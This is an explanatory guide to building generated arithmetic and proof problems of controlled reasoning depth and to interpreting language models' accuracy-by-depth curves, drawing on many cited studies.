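# Measuring language model accuracy against reasoning depth with arithmetic, proof and grid-path problems

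## What an accuracy-by-depth curve measures

An accuracy-by-depth curve shows how a language model's accuracy, the share of problems with known answers that it gets right, changes with reasoning depth. Reasoning depth is the number of steps a solution takes, where each step needs the result of the one before. Most reasoning tests are fixed lists of questions, but a short computer program can generate some kinds of problems at any length, such as multiplying long numbers, checking whether a conclusion follows through a chain of rules, or finding a path across a grid. Testers can use these problems to vary the depth and plot accuracy against it.

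In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models from early 2023 on generated problems of this kind and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. Their definitions of depth and width are the most useful for building such a test.

### One score, several possible causes

Suppose two models both score about 60% on a test in which every problem takes 50 steps. Model A has never learned one of the rules, which comes up in 40% of problems of any length, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Model B knows all the rules but gets one step in a hundred wrong, and one wrong step spoils the answer. Their scores on this test don't distinguish them, but their scores on shorter and longer problems of the same kind do. A scores 60% at both 5 and 100 steps, while B's score falls from 95% to 37%.

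Real failures have more causes than these two. According to *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a model can fail because it lacks knowledge, misreads the prompt, fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or loses its place among the intermediate steps. The paper points out that a test of fixed difficulty does not separate these causes, so its benchmark keeps the content of a task the same and changes only the number of steps, from 5 to 50.

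*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of a model that can do a single update but usually fails at a long series of them. Each prompt states how many points three people start with, lists some gains, losses and transfers, and asks for one person's final total. The model has almost no room to write anything but the answer. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered all 90 questions with one update, 31 of 60 with three to seven, and 5 of 140 with ten to a hundred.

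*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of words and their number values, and each turn names one word whose value the model must add to a running total. All but the two smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had lost the total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Those models answered without writing out any reasoning. When models were allowed to reason at length first, GPT-5 summed 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, so the length at which accuracy falls can change by orders of magnitude with the test conditions.

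The shortest problem on the curve has to use every rule that the longest one uses. Otherwise, a gap in knowledge can be mistaken for accumulated error. For example, 7 × 49 requires carrying but 7 × 9 doesn't, so a model whose accuracy drops between them may not know how to carry.

### Depth, width and average parallelism

Counting steps requires deciding what a step is. Dziri and colleagues start from an algorithm and a set of primitives, the operations that each count as one step. For long multiplication, their primitives are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit of a number, carrying, and joining digits together. Running the algorithm on one input gives a computation graph, in which each value is a node with arrows coming from the values used to compute it. The graph has no loops. The nodes with no incoming arrows are the inputs, and the last node is the answer.

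The layer number of a node is the length of the longest path to it from any input. For 7 × 49 = 343 the layers are these:

| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | the input digits 7, 4 and 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63; 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | last digit of 63, which is 3; carry 6 |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | last digit of 34, which is 4; carry 3 |
| 5 | the digits 3, 4 and 3 joined: 343 |

The 34 is in layer 3 even though 28 is ready at layer 1, because the sum can't be computed until the carry is known. Reasoning depth is the largest layer number in the graph, which is five here.

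Width is the number of values that a solver must compute or hold at once. Dziri and colleagues define it as the mode, or most common value, of the nodes' shortest distances to an input. Read literally, this definition gives a distance, but the quantity that fits their stated aim is the number of nodes at the most common distance, which is three in the example. Average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, is easier to compute and harder to misread. In the example it is 11 / 5 = 2.2.

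All of these depths depend on the algorithm and primitives the tester picked. If the solver writes 34 in front of the 3 without splitting it into a digit and a carry, layer 4 disappears and the depth is four. Dziri and colleagues do this in their sample solution of 35 × 90, where they write 31 whole at the end of the row of products. A person who rounds 49 up to 50, multiplies to get 350 and subtracts 7 needs three layers. The difference can be much larger. Keeping a running total of 2,176 numbers takes a chain of more than two thousand additions, but adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes twelve rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn task can be parallelized in this way. Since a tester rarely knows which method a model follows internally, a report of depth should always name the algorithm and primitives used to calculate it.

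Problem size, which the generator sets as the number of digits, the number of lines in a proof or the side of a grid, is a different quantity from depth. With the primitives above, each digit added to 49 adds two layers, a sum and its carry, so 7 × 493 has depth seven. A digit added to the other factor mostly widens the graph, because the solver can work out the new row of products alongside the first. A curve of accuracy against number of digits may therefore mix depth and width. In the maze problems of *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025), the generator sets the grid size and the number of locked doors but not the length of the correct route, so the tester has to measure that length afterwards and sort the problems by it.

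A computation graph can also be written out as a scratchpad, a sequence of intermediate steps in text that the model either sees in a solved example or produces itself before its answer. Dziri and colleagues build their scratchpads by listing the graph's nodes so that each value comes after the values it depends on. A few-shot prompt puts solved problems, with or without scratchpads, before the test question, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

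### The baseline: p to the power N

The simplest prediction for the curve assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, that errors on different steps are independent, and that any error makes the answer wrong. The model then solves an N-step problem with probability p^N. With p = 0.99 and N = 50, that is 0.605, model B's score in the example above. Here p is the probability of getting a step right when all earlier steps were right. Sinha and colleagues' "step accuracy" differs slightly because it also counts a correct addition to an already wrong total.

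Two summary numbers follow from p. The 50% horizon H is the depth at which accuracy reaches one half. Setting p^H = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ −0.693 / ln p.

The decay length L0, which Ramezanali and colleagues use, is the depth at which accuracy has fallen to 1/e, about 37%. Setting p^L0 = 1/e gives

L0 = −1 / ln p,

and the whole curve can be written as exp(−N / L0). The horizon is always 0.693 times the decay length, so either number determines the other.

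| Per-step accuracy p | Accuracy at 50 steps | 50% horizon | Decay length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 6.6 steps | 9.5 steps |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13.5 steps | 19.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 69 steps | 99.5 steps |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 693 steps | 999.5 steps |

For small error rates, the decay length is close to one divided by the error rate. This approximation slightly overestimates it, because (1 − ε)^N never exceeds e^(−εN) for an error rate ε, an inequality that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives. On their mazes, Ramezanali and colleagues found decay lengths from 85.7 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash down to 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, which convert to 50% horizons of about 59 moves and 1 move.

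On an exponential curve, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so high success rates require much shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord proposed the exponential curve for AI agents on software tasks, with length measured in minutes of human work, but has since given it up for those data, as Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The conversions remain correct for any exponential curve.

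Some measured curves come close to p^N. Chapra and colleagues fitted p = 0.987 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on a task of tracking seven changing variables. The formula predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the model scored 55% on the 40 problems of that length. Success also fell geometrically across nine models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026). However, the models in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) stayed near perfect and then dropped faster than an exponential. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that every token (a word or piece of a word) has the same error rate. So p^N is best treated as a reference line for measuring departures.

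N must count every step the answer needs, including those off the longest chain, because any of them can fail. Dziri and colleagues prove that errors compound exponentially through steps done in parallel as well as in sequence. The graph for 7 × 49 has depth five but eight computed values. If each value is right 99% of the time, all eight are right 92% of the time, whereas using the depth alone would give 95%. In general, if every layer holds w steps, accuracy at depth D is p^(wD), and the decay length in layers is −1 / (w ln p). Doubling the width therefore halves the decay length, even though the model is just as accurate on each step.

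### What has to stay fixed while depth varies

The curve isolates depth only if nothing else that affects accuracy changes along with it, and in generated problems several things change by default.

Prompt length is the hardest factor to control, since a longer chain usually needs more facts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated logic programs of increasing proof depth and found a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length. They then wrote new programs and asked about conclusions at several depths within each one, so that the text stayed the same. Four models were tested on both designs. In the first, their accuracy fell from 99% at depth 0 to 70% at depth 10, while the median prompt grew from 133 to about 2,500 tokens. In the second, with the prompt held at about 2,600 tokens, accuracy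 fell from 86% to 68%, so depth still mattered, but the drop was smaller. The second design still doesn't control for how much of the text a question uses, which increases with depth.

Padding short problems with irrelevant facts until all prompts are equally long would add a different difficulty. Ramezanali and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on mazes with routes of 40 to 60 moves fell from over 70% to about 20% as they added distracting facts. Few-shot examples can also lengthen the prompt unnoticed. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) gave models four solved traces of a short program and asked them to trace the same program line by line. The input grew from about 1,500 tokens for the shortest traces to 13,000 for the longest.

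In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions of the problem shared. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of this effect. The baseline assumes instead that the first steps of a long problem are as easy as the same steps on their own.

Width needs to be held constant for the reason in the formula above, and also because holding more values at once may make each step harder. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models could reliably count one word in a text but did considerably worse when counting several at once. The number of relevant steps is also easy to leave uncontrolled. Hou and colleagues label depth by the total number of updates to all three people, but only the updates to the person in the question affect the answer, typically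 2 out of 3 in the shortest problems and about 45 out of 100 in the longest. They state that their depth curve does not isolate the effect of adding steps to the same problem.

Testers use "vocabulary" to mean the names, numbers and operations in the problems. Sinha and colleagues kept to common five-letter words and values between −99 and 99 to avoid errors caused by how a model splits text into tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote their rules in the programming language Prolog so that models could not rely on their existing beliefs about the subject. Even when the inputs stay in the same range, a running total of positive numbers keeps growing, so later additions involve more digits than early ones.

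The answer format can affect accuracy more than the depth does. Across 18 models, Hou and colleagues measured 31.7% accuracy on their problems of three to seven updates when the reply had to be a single number within 16 tokens. Accuracy on the same problems was 88.0% when they asked for written steps and a final line with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 60 correct out of 60. On the longer problems, which also had the 16-token limit, all of its replies were truncated, so its flat line at zero there has nothing to do with depth.

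Finally, the curve depends on the chance rate, the accuracy that guessing would give. On yes/no questions with equally many of each answer, it is 50%. If a model guesses whenever its chain breaks, the expected accuracy is p^N + (1 − p^N) / 2. This gives 80% where the plain formula gives 60.5%, and it stays above 50% at every depth. A 50% horizon is then meaningless, and the equivalent threshold is 75%, halfway between perfect and chance. A model can also score at chance without guessing randomly. At great depths, several of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' models answered "unprovable" to nearly everything, and always giving that answer scores exactly 50% on a balanced set. Hou and colleagues discarded problems in which the person's final total equalled the starting one, since a model could have got those right by copying a number from the prompt.

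## Building arithmetic problems of a chosen depth

Arithmetic problems are the easiest kind to generate, because a few lines of code can write a new one and compute its answer. Controlling their depth is harder, because adding digits barely deepens a typical addition and makes a multiplication both deeper and wider. To get a particular depth, a tester has to choose digits that produce it or chain several operations.

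### The generator

Addition, multiplication and chained operations can all use the same procedure:

1. Choose the operation, the problem sizes and the number of problems per size. Save the random seed, so that other people can regenerate the same set.
2. Draw the operands at random. For d-digit numbers, draw evenly from 10^(d−1) to 10^d − 1, so that no number starts with a zero.
3. Compute the answer with exact whole-number arithmetic.
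4. Run the chosen algorithm on the operands and save every intermediate value, along with the depth, the width and the total number of steps.
5. Discard duplicates and draw replacements.

Step 3 needs care because some programming languages round large numbers without warning. sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, asked 67 models to multiply pairs of numbers up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That product has 18 digits, but JavaScript's standard numbers are exact only to about 16. The first run therefore used a slightly wrong reference answer, so that run's finding that no model could solve the hardest problem is unreliable.

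With the record from step 4, a tester can later sort the same answers by a different measure of difficulty without running the models again. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) saved the carry into and out of every column of each addition, the number and positions of the carries, and the longest run of carries.

Duplicates are common among short problems. There are only 81 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9, so a set of 100 one-digit problems has to repeat some. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) used every possible pair for the smallest multiplications, up to the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and sampled larger ones without replacement. If 12 × 34 and 34 × 12 count as the same problem, only 4,095 of the 8,100 are distinct.

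Short problems are also likely to appear in a model's training data. Dalton tested the open model Olmo-3-7B and searched 2.6 million public records from the later stages of its training. The records contained 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in the test, one of the 98 four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. High accuracy on short problems may therefore come partly from recall.

### Addition: planting a carry chain

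In column addition, a column's two digits usually determine whether it sends a carry to the left. If they add up to 10 or more, it always does, and if they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to exactly 9, the column passes on any carry it receives from the right and otherwise sends none.

| Problem | Column sums, left to right | Answer | Longest run of 9s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3472 + 6528 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 10000 | 3 |
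| 3472 + 6527 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9999 | 4 |
| 3472 + 1416 | 4, 8, 8, 8 | 4888 | 0 |

All three problems have four-digit operands. In the first, the units column starts a carry and the other three pass it on, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the operands. Changing 6528 to 6527 removes that carry and changes every digit of the answer. In the last problem, no column has to be worked out before another, so a solver can write the whole answer once it has the column sums.

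For a solver that passes the carry along one column at a time, the longest run of columns whose digits add up to 9 is a better measure of depth than the number of steps in the schoolbook method. That method works through the columns from right to left, so counting its steps would give all three problems the same depth.

Long runs are rare in random numbers. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less, 10 to exactly 9, and 45 to 10 or more. A random column therefore has a 10% chance of passing a carry along, and w given columns in a row have a chance of 10^−w. Fewer than one in ten random 100-digit additions contains a run of three. To test longer runs, the tester has to plant them:

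1. Fix the number of digits for the whole set, for example 32, and choose the length and position of the run.
2. In each column of the run, draw the first digit at random and set the second to 9 minus the first.
3. In the column to the right of the run, use digits that add up to 10 or more in half of the problems and to 8 or less in the other half. Otherwise a model could do well by always assuming a carry.
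4. Fill the other columns with random digits that don't add up to 9.

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, planted runs in 32-digit additions to test masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. They trained small models on addition alone. One model, whose training gave extra weight to digits that were already easy for it, solved 99.9% of ordinary additions but only 2.6% of those with a run of 28 or more columns. A model trained without that weighting solved 100% and 99.2%, so random additions alone would barely have distinguished the two.

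General language models can have trouble with much shorter runs. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Mistral and Gemma models answered three-digit additions directly. They usually got the first digit right if the next column alone determined the carry, but often got it wrong if they had to look two columns ahead.

Planted problems also need variety. In Dalton's test, the additions in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest group, with 96.8% to 100% correct across three training stages of the model. The hardest group, at 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggested carries but formed no long chain. The planted problems may have been too similar to each other, which could explain why this result seems to contradict those above. Only 98 of the 128 problems at each length were different. Random six-digit additions almost never repeat, so nearly all of the 30 duplicates at that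 length must be among the 64 planted problems, and each group's score depends on few distinct problems. The only four-digit test problem that also appeared in the training data was 9999 + 1 = 10000, which is a carry chain. Drawing the digits of the run at random, as in step 2, avoids such familiar cases.

### Why long random additions still fail

Accuracy also falls as random additions get longer, even though their depth hardly changes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to add two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate on long numbers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were "close carry errors", in which the model carried when a column summed to 9 or failed to carry when it summed to 10. About 20% of the columns in a random addition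 sum to 9 or 10.

They proposed that accuracy follows the p^N baseline, with N counting only these columns. To test this, they selected additions with exactly 15 such columns, which typically have about 75 digits, and looked at where the first carry error occurred. The results were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last of the 15. If p is 0.99, predicted accuracy is about 90% at 50 digits and 82% at 100. This decline comes from a growing number of separate chances to fail, though it looks like a decline with depth.

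This affects planted problems too, because a longer run adds more columns that sum to 9 or 10. A tester can remove the effect by giving every problem the same number of columns that sum to 9, such as 12 out of 32, and varying only how many of them are adjacent.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of why these columns are fragile. They define a quantity called the carry potential for each column:

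Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the thousands column of the three problems in the table above, Φ is 1.000, 0.999 and 0.888. They propose that a model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down, so it would easily confuse the first two and rarely get the third wrong. In tests of Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers, errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number.

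A run of w nines puts Φ within 10^−w of 1. If this explanation is right, accuracy on the carry falls to chance once the run is long enough for noise to hide this difference, and longer runs change little. A model that passed the carry from column to column would keep losing accuracy with every column. Testing the model on planted runs of different lengths can distinguish these two cases.

### Tokenisation and digit order

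How a model splits numbers into tokens can also create a pattern in the accuracy curve. GPT-5's tokeniser cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was divisible by three, so that every group was full. Most of its errors were misalignments, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one.

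Testing only lengths divisible by three removes the ripple for models that group digits in threes. Adding separators between the digits is riskier. When Dalton put a vertical bar between neighbouring digits and explained the notation in the prompt, the fully trained Olmo model scored 56.3% accuracy, compared with 85.9% on ordinary numbers.

Digit order matters because a model normally writes the first digit of the answer first, and that digit can depend on every column to its right. If the model starts from the last digit, each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column. Kim and No tested this with LLaDA-8B, a general diffusion language model, on 200 additions containing runs of 28 columns. The model failed on 8.5% of them when it filled in its most confident digits first, and on none when it worked from the last digit to the first.

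By contrast, asking an ordinary model to write its answer backwards lowered its accuracy. In Dalton's test, the fully trained model fell to 56.9%, and the model from the earliest of the three training stages fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. The reversed problems were a separate random sample, but that is unlikely to explain drops this large. Kim and No changed the order in which the model filled in a normally written number, whereas Olmo had to write reversed numbers, which it had probably seldom seen in training. For most tests, it is safer to keep the final answer in normal order and let the model work from right to left in its written reasoning.

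### Multiplication: depth and width grow together

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one factor by every digit of the other, so two k-digit numbers need k² digit products. The depth grows much more slowly. With the primitives from the previous section, one row of the calculation (a k-digit number times a single digit) takes 2k + 1 layers, and adding up the rows takes further layers.

| Digits in each factor | Digit products | Layers in one row | Accuracy if each product is right 99% of the time |
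|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 96% |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 91% |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 85% |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 21 | 37% |

Under this simple model, doubling the number of digits lowers accuracy from p to p⁴. Real accuracy can fall faster. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right in 2023, so the simple model would predict 39% on four-digit products, but Dziri and colleagues measured 4%.

Multiplying a k-digit number by a single digit is a better way to vary depth. The computation graph has 5k + 1 nodes in 2k + 1 layers, so average parallelism stays below 2.5 however long the number is.

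Zeros are another way to control difficulty, since they reduce the work without shortening the numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, April 2026) built problems from digit patterns with and without zeros. They measured difficulty as C, the total number of digits in both factors multiplied by the number of those digits that are not zero. C is 36 for 473 × 368 and 24 for 470 × 360. They gave models 10,000 problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio, and fitted a curve of accuracy against C for each model.

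On problems written in ordinary numerals, accuracy fell to 50% at a C of 53.0 for GPT-4o, 68.6 for GPT-5.4, 69.9 for Grok 4.20 and 74.2 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Multiplying two k-digit numbers without zeros has a C of 4k², so these thresholds correspond to about 3.6 to 4.3 digits per factor. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a C of 100. In a second test it began to fail at around 360, on products of two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

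C is only a rough count of steps. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a one-digit number and multiplying two five-digit numbers both have C = 100, but the first takes 9 single-digit multiplications and the second takes 25. Testers should also record the number of single-digit multiplications with a non-zero result, which is easy to compute exactly.

Carries add to the difficulty. In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models were given only the problem and an equals sign and could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room for intermediate steps. At nearly every size, accuracy fell as more columns of the long multiplication produced a carry, from none in 40 × 22, for example, to three in 99 × 55.

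Their results for Gemma-4-E2B can be used to check the k² rule. It solved 40% of two-by-two-digit problems, which need 4 digit products, and 0.8% of three-by-four-digit problems, which need 12. If every digit product had the same chance of being right and there were no other sources of error, it would have solved 6.4% of the three-by-four-digit problems. Gemma also solved 11.6% of two-by-four-digit problems, which need 8 digit products, but only 2.6% of three-by-three-digit problems, which need 9. The additions and carries that combine the rows probably account for some of the gap.

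Bolton and colleagues also tested the carry-potential explanation on multiplication. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit factors, it fitted worse than a flat line. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. The parity pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may not be a general feature of multiplication errors.

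The scoring rule can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026), a study of nine kinds of difficulty in algebra, included products of numbers with up to 15 digits. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% with eight-digit factors. These scores seem inconsistent with GPT-4o's 50% at fewer than four digits, probably because the study accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct one, so the first few digits of a 16-digit product were enough. Wrong answers are often close. In Bolton and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-2B's were off by only 1.1% on average. Since the first and last digits of a product are also the easiest to guess, a test of multi-step calculation should require every digit.

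There is less evidence for newer frontier models. In the June 2026 update of sanand0's check, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30. The check repeats seven fixed, public problems five times each, and models may well have seen that product before. The scores show that these models can multiply long numbers, but not how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written working, most models exceed 90% on three-digit products, but frontier models can't do five-digit products. None of these tests covers a frontier model released after June 2026.

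### Chained operations

The generator starts with a number and repeatedly applies a random operator and a small operand to the running result. The depth equals the number of operations, so ((3 + 4) × 2) − 5 has depth 3.

The running result needs limits, because repeated multiplication soon makes the numbers long and each step harder. Patil and colleagues kept it between −50,000 and 500,000 and never let it reach zero, because a zero would erase all the earlier steps at the next multiplication. They tested seven models with 8 to 235 billion parameters on chains of 1 to 12 operations, at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy dropped from 100% at four operations to 0% at five, and no model solved a chain of twelve.

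These cliffs may be less sharp than they look. The study reports using 50 problems per level, but some of its scores are 17% and 67%, which match one and four correct answers out of six but no whole number out of 50. With six problems, a model whose true accuracy is 70% would get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

The same study tested width by asking models to add up K products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven models were perfect up to 12 products and had collapsed by 30. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a fixed limit in the architecture, but adding K products one after another also takes K − 1 dependent additions, so depth grew along with width. GPT-5 summed 2,176 values in Sinha and colleagues' test, which also makes a fixed limit of 20 to 30 unlikely. Patil and colleagues also claim that an expression nested d levels deep requires 2^d results at once. In their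 own problems, though, each bracket contains only one further bracket, so a solver working outwards from the innermost one needs a single running value.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026) reports the largest test of chained arithmetic, with 55,000 generated problems and 15 open models of 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each problem gives two input numbers and a list of steps such as S5 = S4 / S2, and the prompt tells the model to carry out every step in order and show the results. The models ran at temperature 0 with up to 32,768 output tokens. Average accuracy, counting only a model's first answer to each problem, fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps.

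That average combines different models and operations of very different difficulty, so it doesn't show how any one model's accuracy falls with depth. If every problem had the same per-step accuracy, 63% at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95, but the mixture keeps the average much higher. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division. Testers should fit a curve to one model and one kind of problem at a time.

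The multiplication problems also had no limit on the values, which grew beyond 10^190, so the numbers became longer as the chains did. For problems with division or decimal inputs, the program computed the reference answers in ordinary floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, and the scoring compared answers after rounding to three decimal places. The scoring could therefore mark an exact answer wrong when the result was very large. Using whole numbers or exact fractions avoids this.

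Steps can also cancel each other out. In an example procedure from the study, the first two steps are S3 = S1 + S2 and S4 = S3 − S2, so S4 equals S1. A generator should reject procedures in which one step undoes another, since a model could skip both and still reach the right answer.

Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step could reach for its inputs, which they call look-back. At a look-back of 1, each step builds on the result just before it. At 7, each step combines two of the last seven values, chosen at random. Increasing look-back from 1 to 7 lowered average accuracy by about 24 points. Part of this drop may come from the choice of operations, because the longer look-backs used only procedures that mix all four operations. Average accuracy was 22 points lower on mixed procedures than on those with a single operation, so a fair comparison would also use mixed procedures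 at look-back 1.

Look-back also changes the depth. At a look-back of 7, each value has seven chances to be picked, with a probability of 2/7 each time, so about 10% of the values are never used again. In a 95-step procedure, fewer than 95 steps therefore affect the answer, and the longest chain of dependent steps is shorter still. The generator should trace the graph back from the final answer and record the measured depth.

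## Building proof problems of a chosen depth

In chained arithmetic, the numbers grow with the length of the chain. Proofs avoid this difficulty because the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" is the same size at any depth. But many proof problems have only two possible answers, and the text of a problem usually grows much faster than its depth.

### Deciding, checking and writing

A tester can ask a model to decide whether a statement follows from some premises, to check a finished proof line by line, or to write a proof. A proof length of N lines means something different in each task.

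To decide, the model has to find the chain of inferences itself. If the proof is a single chain, N is also the reasoning depth. The answer is yes or no, so guessing scores 50%.

To check a proof, the model only has to see whether each line follows from the lines it cites. All the lines are in the prompt, so it could check them in any order. The computation graph for an N-line proof is therefore N checks wide and only a layer or two deep. If accuracy falls as N grows, it is mostly because the model has more separate chances to fail, as with long random additions. Proofs with temporary assumptions are a partial exception, because the model has to keep track of which assumptions still apply at each line.

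To write a proof, the model has to find the chain of steps and express it in a notation that a program can check, so a model that guesses scores close to zero. Because the model chooses the length of its own proof, the tester should measure depth by the shortest known proof.

The length of a proof depends on the proof system. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that one line in the proof assistant Lean can correspond to thousands of steps in Metamath, a system with very few rules. Even within one system, proofs of the same statement can differ in length. In the Hilbert calculus, which has three axiom patterns and one rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved "if A, then not not A" in 9 steps and GPT-5.2 in 25.

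Three early generated tests, RuleTaker (2020), ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023), stated rules in simple English and went no deeper than five steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou class all three as highly saturated, meaning that most models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. MathGAP, a later generator, builds arithmetic word problems from proof trees.

### Planting an error in a valid proof

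The checking task lets a tester lower the guessing rate from 1/2 to about 1/N, by asking where the error is:

1. Generate a valid proof of N lines. Number each line and state which rule and which earlier lines it uses.
2. Draw a position k between 1 and N, with every position equally likely, and record it.
3. Replace line k with a statement that doesn't follow from the lines it cites. Use only symbols that already occur in the problem.
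4. Rewrite the later lines so that each one follows from the lines it cites, including the false one.
5. Run a proof checker to confirm that line k is the only line that fails.
6. Put both the valid proof and its corrupted twin in the test. Ask for the number of the first line that doesn't follow, or 0 if every line does.

In an example with five lines, the premises are A and the rules A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E, E → F, G → H and H → F.

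| Line | Valid proof | Corrupted proof (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, from A and A → B | B, from A and A → B |
| 2 | C, from line 1 and B → C | C, from line 1 and B → C |
| 3 | D, from line 2 and C → D | G, from line 2 and C → D |
| 4 | E, from line 3 and D → E | H, from line 3 and G → H |
| 5 | F, from line 4 and E → F | F, from line 4 and H → F |

The correct answers are 0 and 3. F follows from the premises, so a model that judges only the conclusion will accept both proofs. The rules G → H and H → F keep lines 4 and 5 sound in the corrupted version. If the tester had changed only line 3, line 4 would have applied D → E to G, and the proof would have had two faulty lines.

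Without steps 4 and 5, "the first bad line" can be ambiguous. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible inconsistency may come after the mistake that caused it. The question also has to define what counts as an error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the instructions define a step as wrong if the model cannot justify it from the problem statement and earlier verified steps. They ask for a single step number on the last line, and one version allows 0.

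*FaithSieve* (2026), which tests the checking of mathematical proofs, reports binary accuracy (is the proof valid?) and exact accuracy, which also requires the right line number for an invalid proof. If half the proofs are valid, a model that always answers 0, meaning no error, gets 50% on both measures. The tester should therefore score the corrupted proofs separately. On these, always answering 0 gets 0%, and picking a random line of an N-line proof gets 1/N on average, which is 20% for five lines and 2% for fifty.

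A stricter option is to count a pair as solved only if the model accepts the valid proof and finds the error in its twin. A model that guesses 0 (no error) with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the N lines at random, solves q(1 − q)/N of the pairs on average. This is at most 1/(4N), or 5% for five lines.

The random position in step 2 matters just as much. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 faulty records of AI systems doing scientific work, and in 68.1% of them the first error was in the opening step. Always naming that step would score 68.1%, versus about 7% for random guessing.

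The position of an error also affects how hard it is to find. Suppose a model judges each line correctly with probability p and stops at the first line it rejects. It then finds an error at line k with probability p^k and accepts a valid N-line proof with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 50, it accepts 60.5% of valid proofs and finds 78% of errors, averaged over all positions, so valid and flawed proofs need separate accuracy curves.

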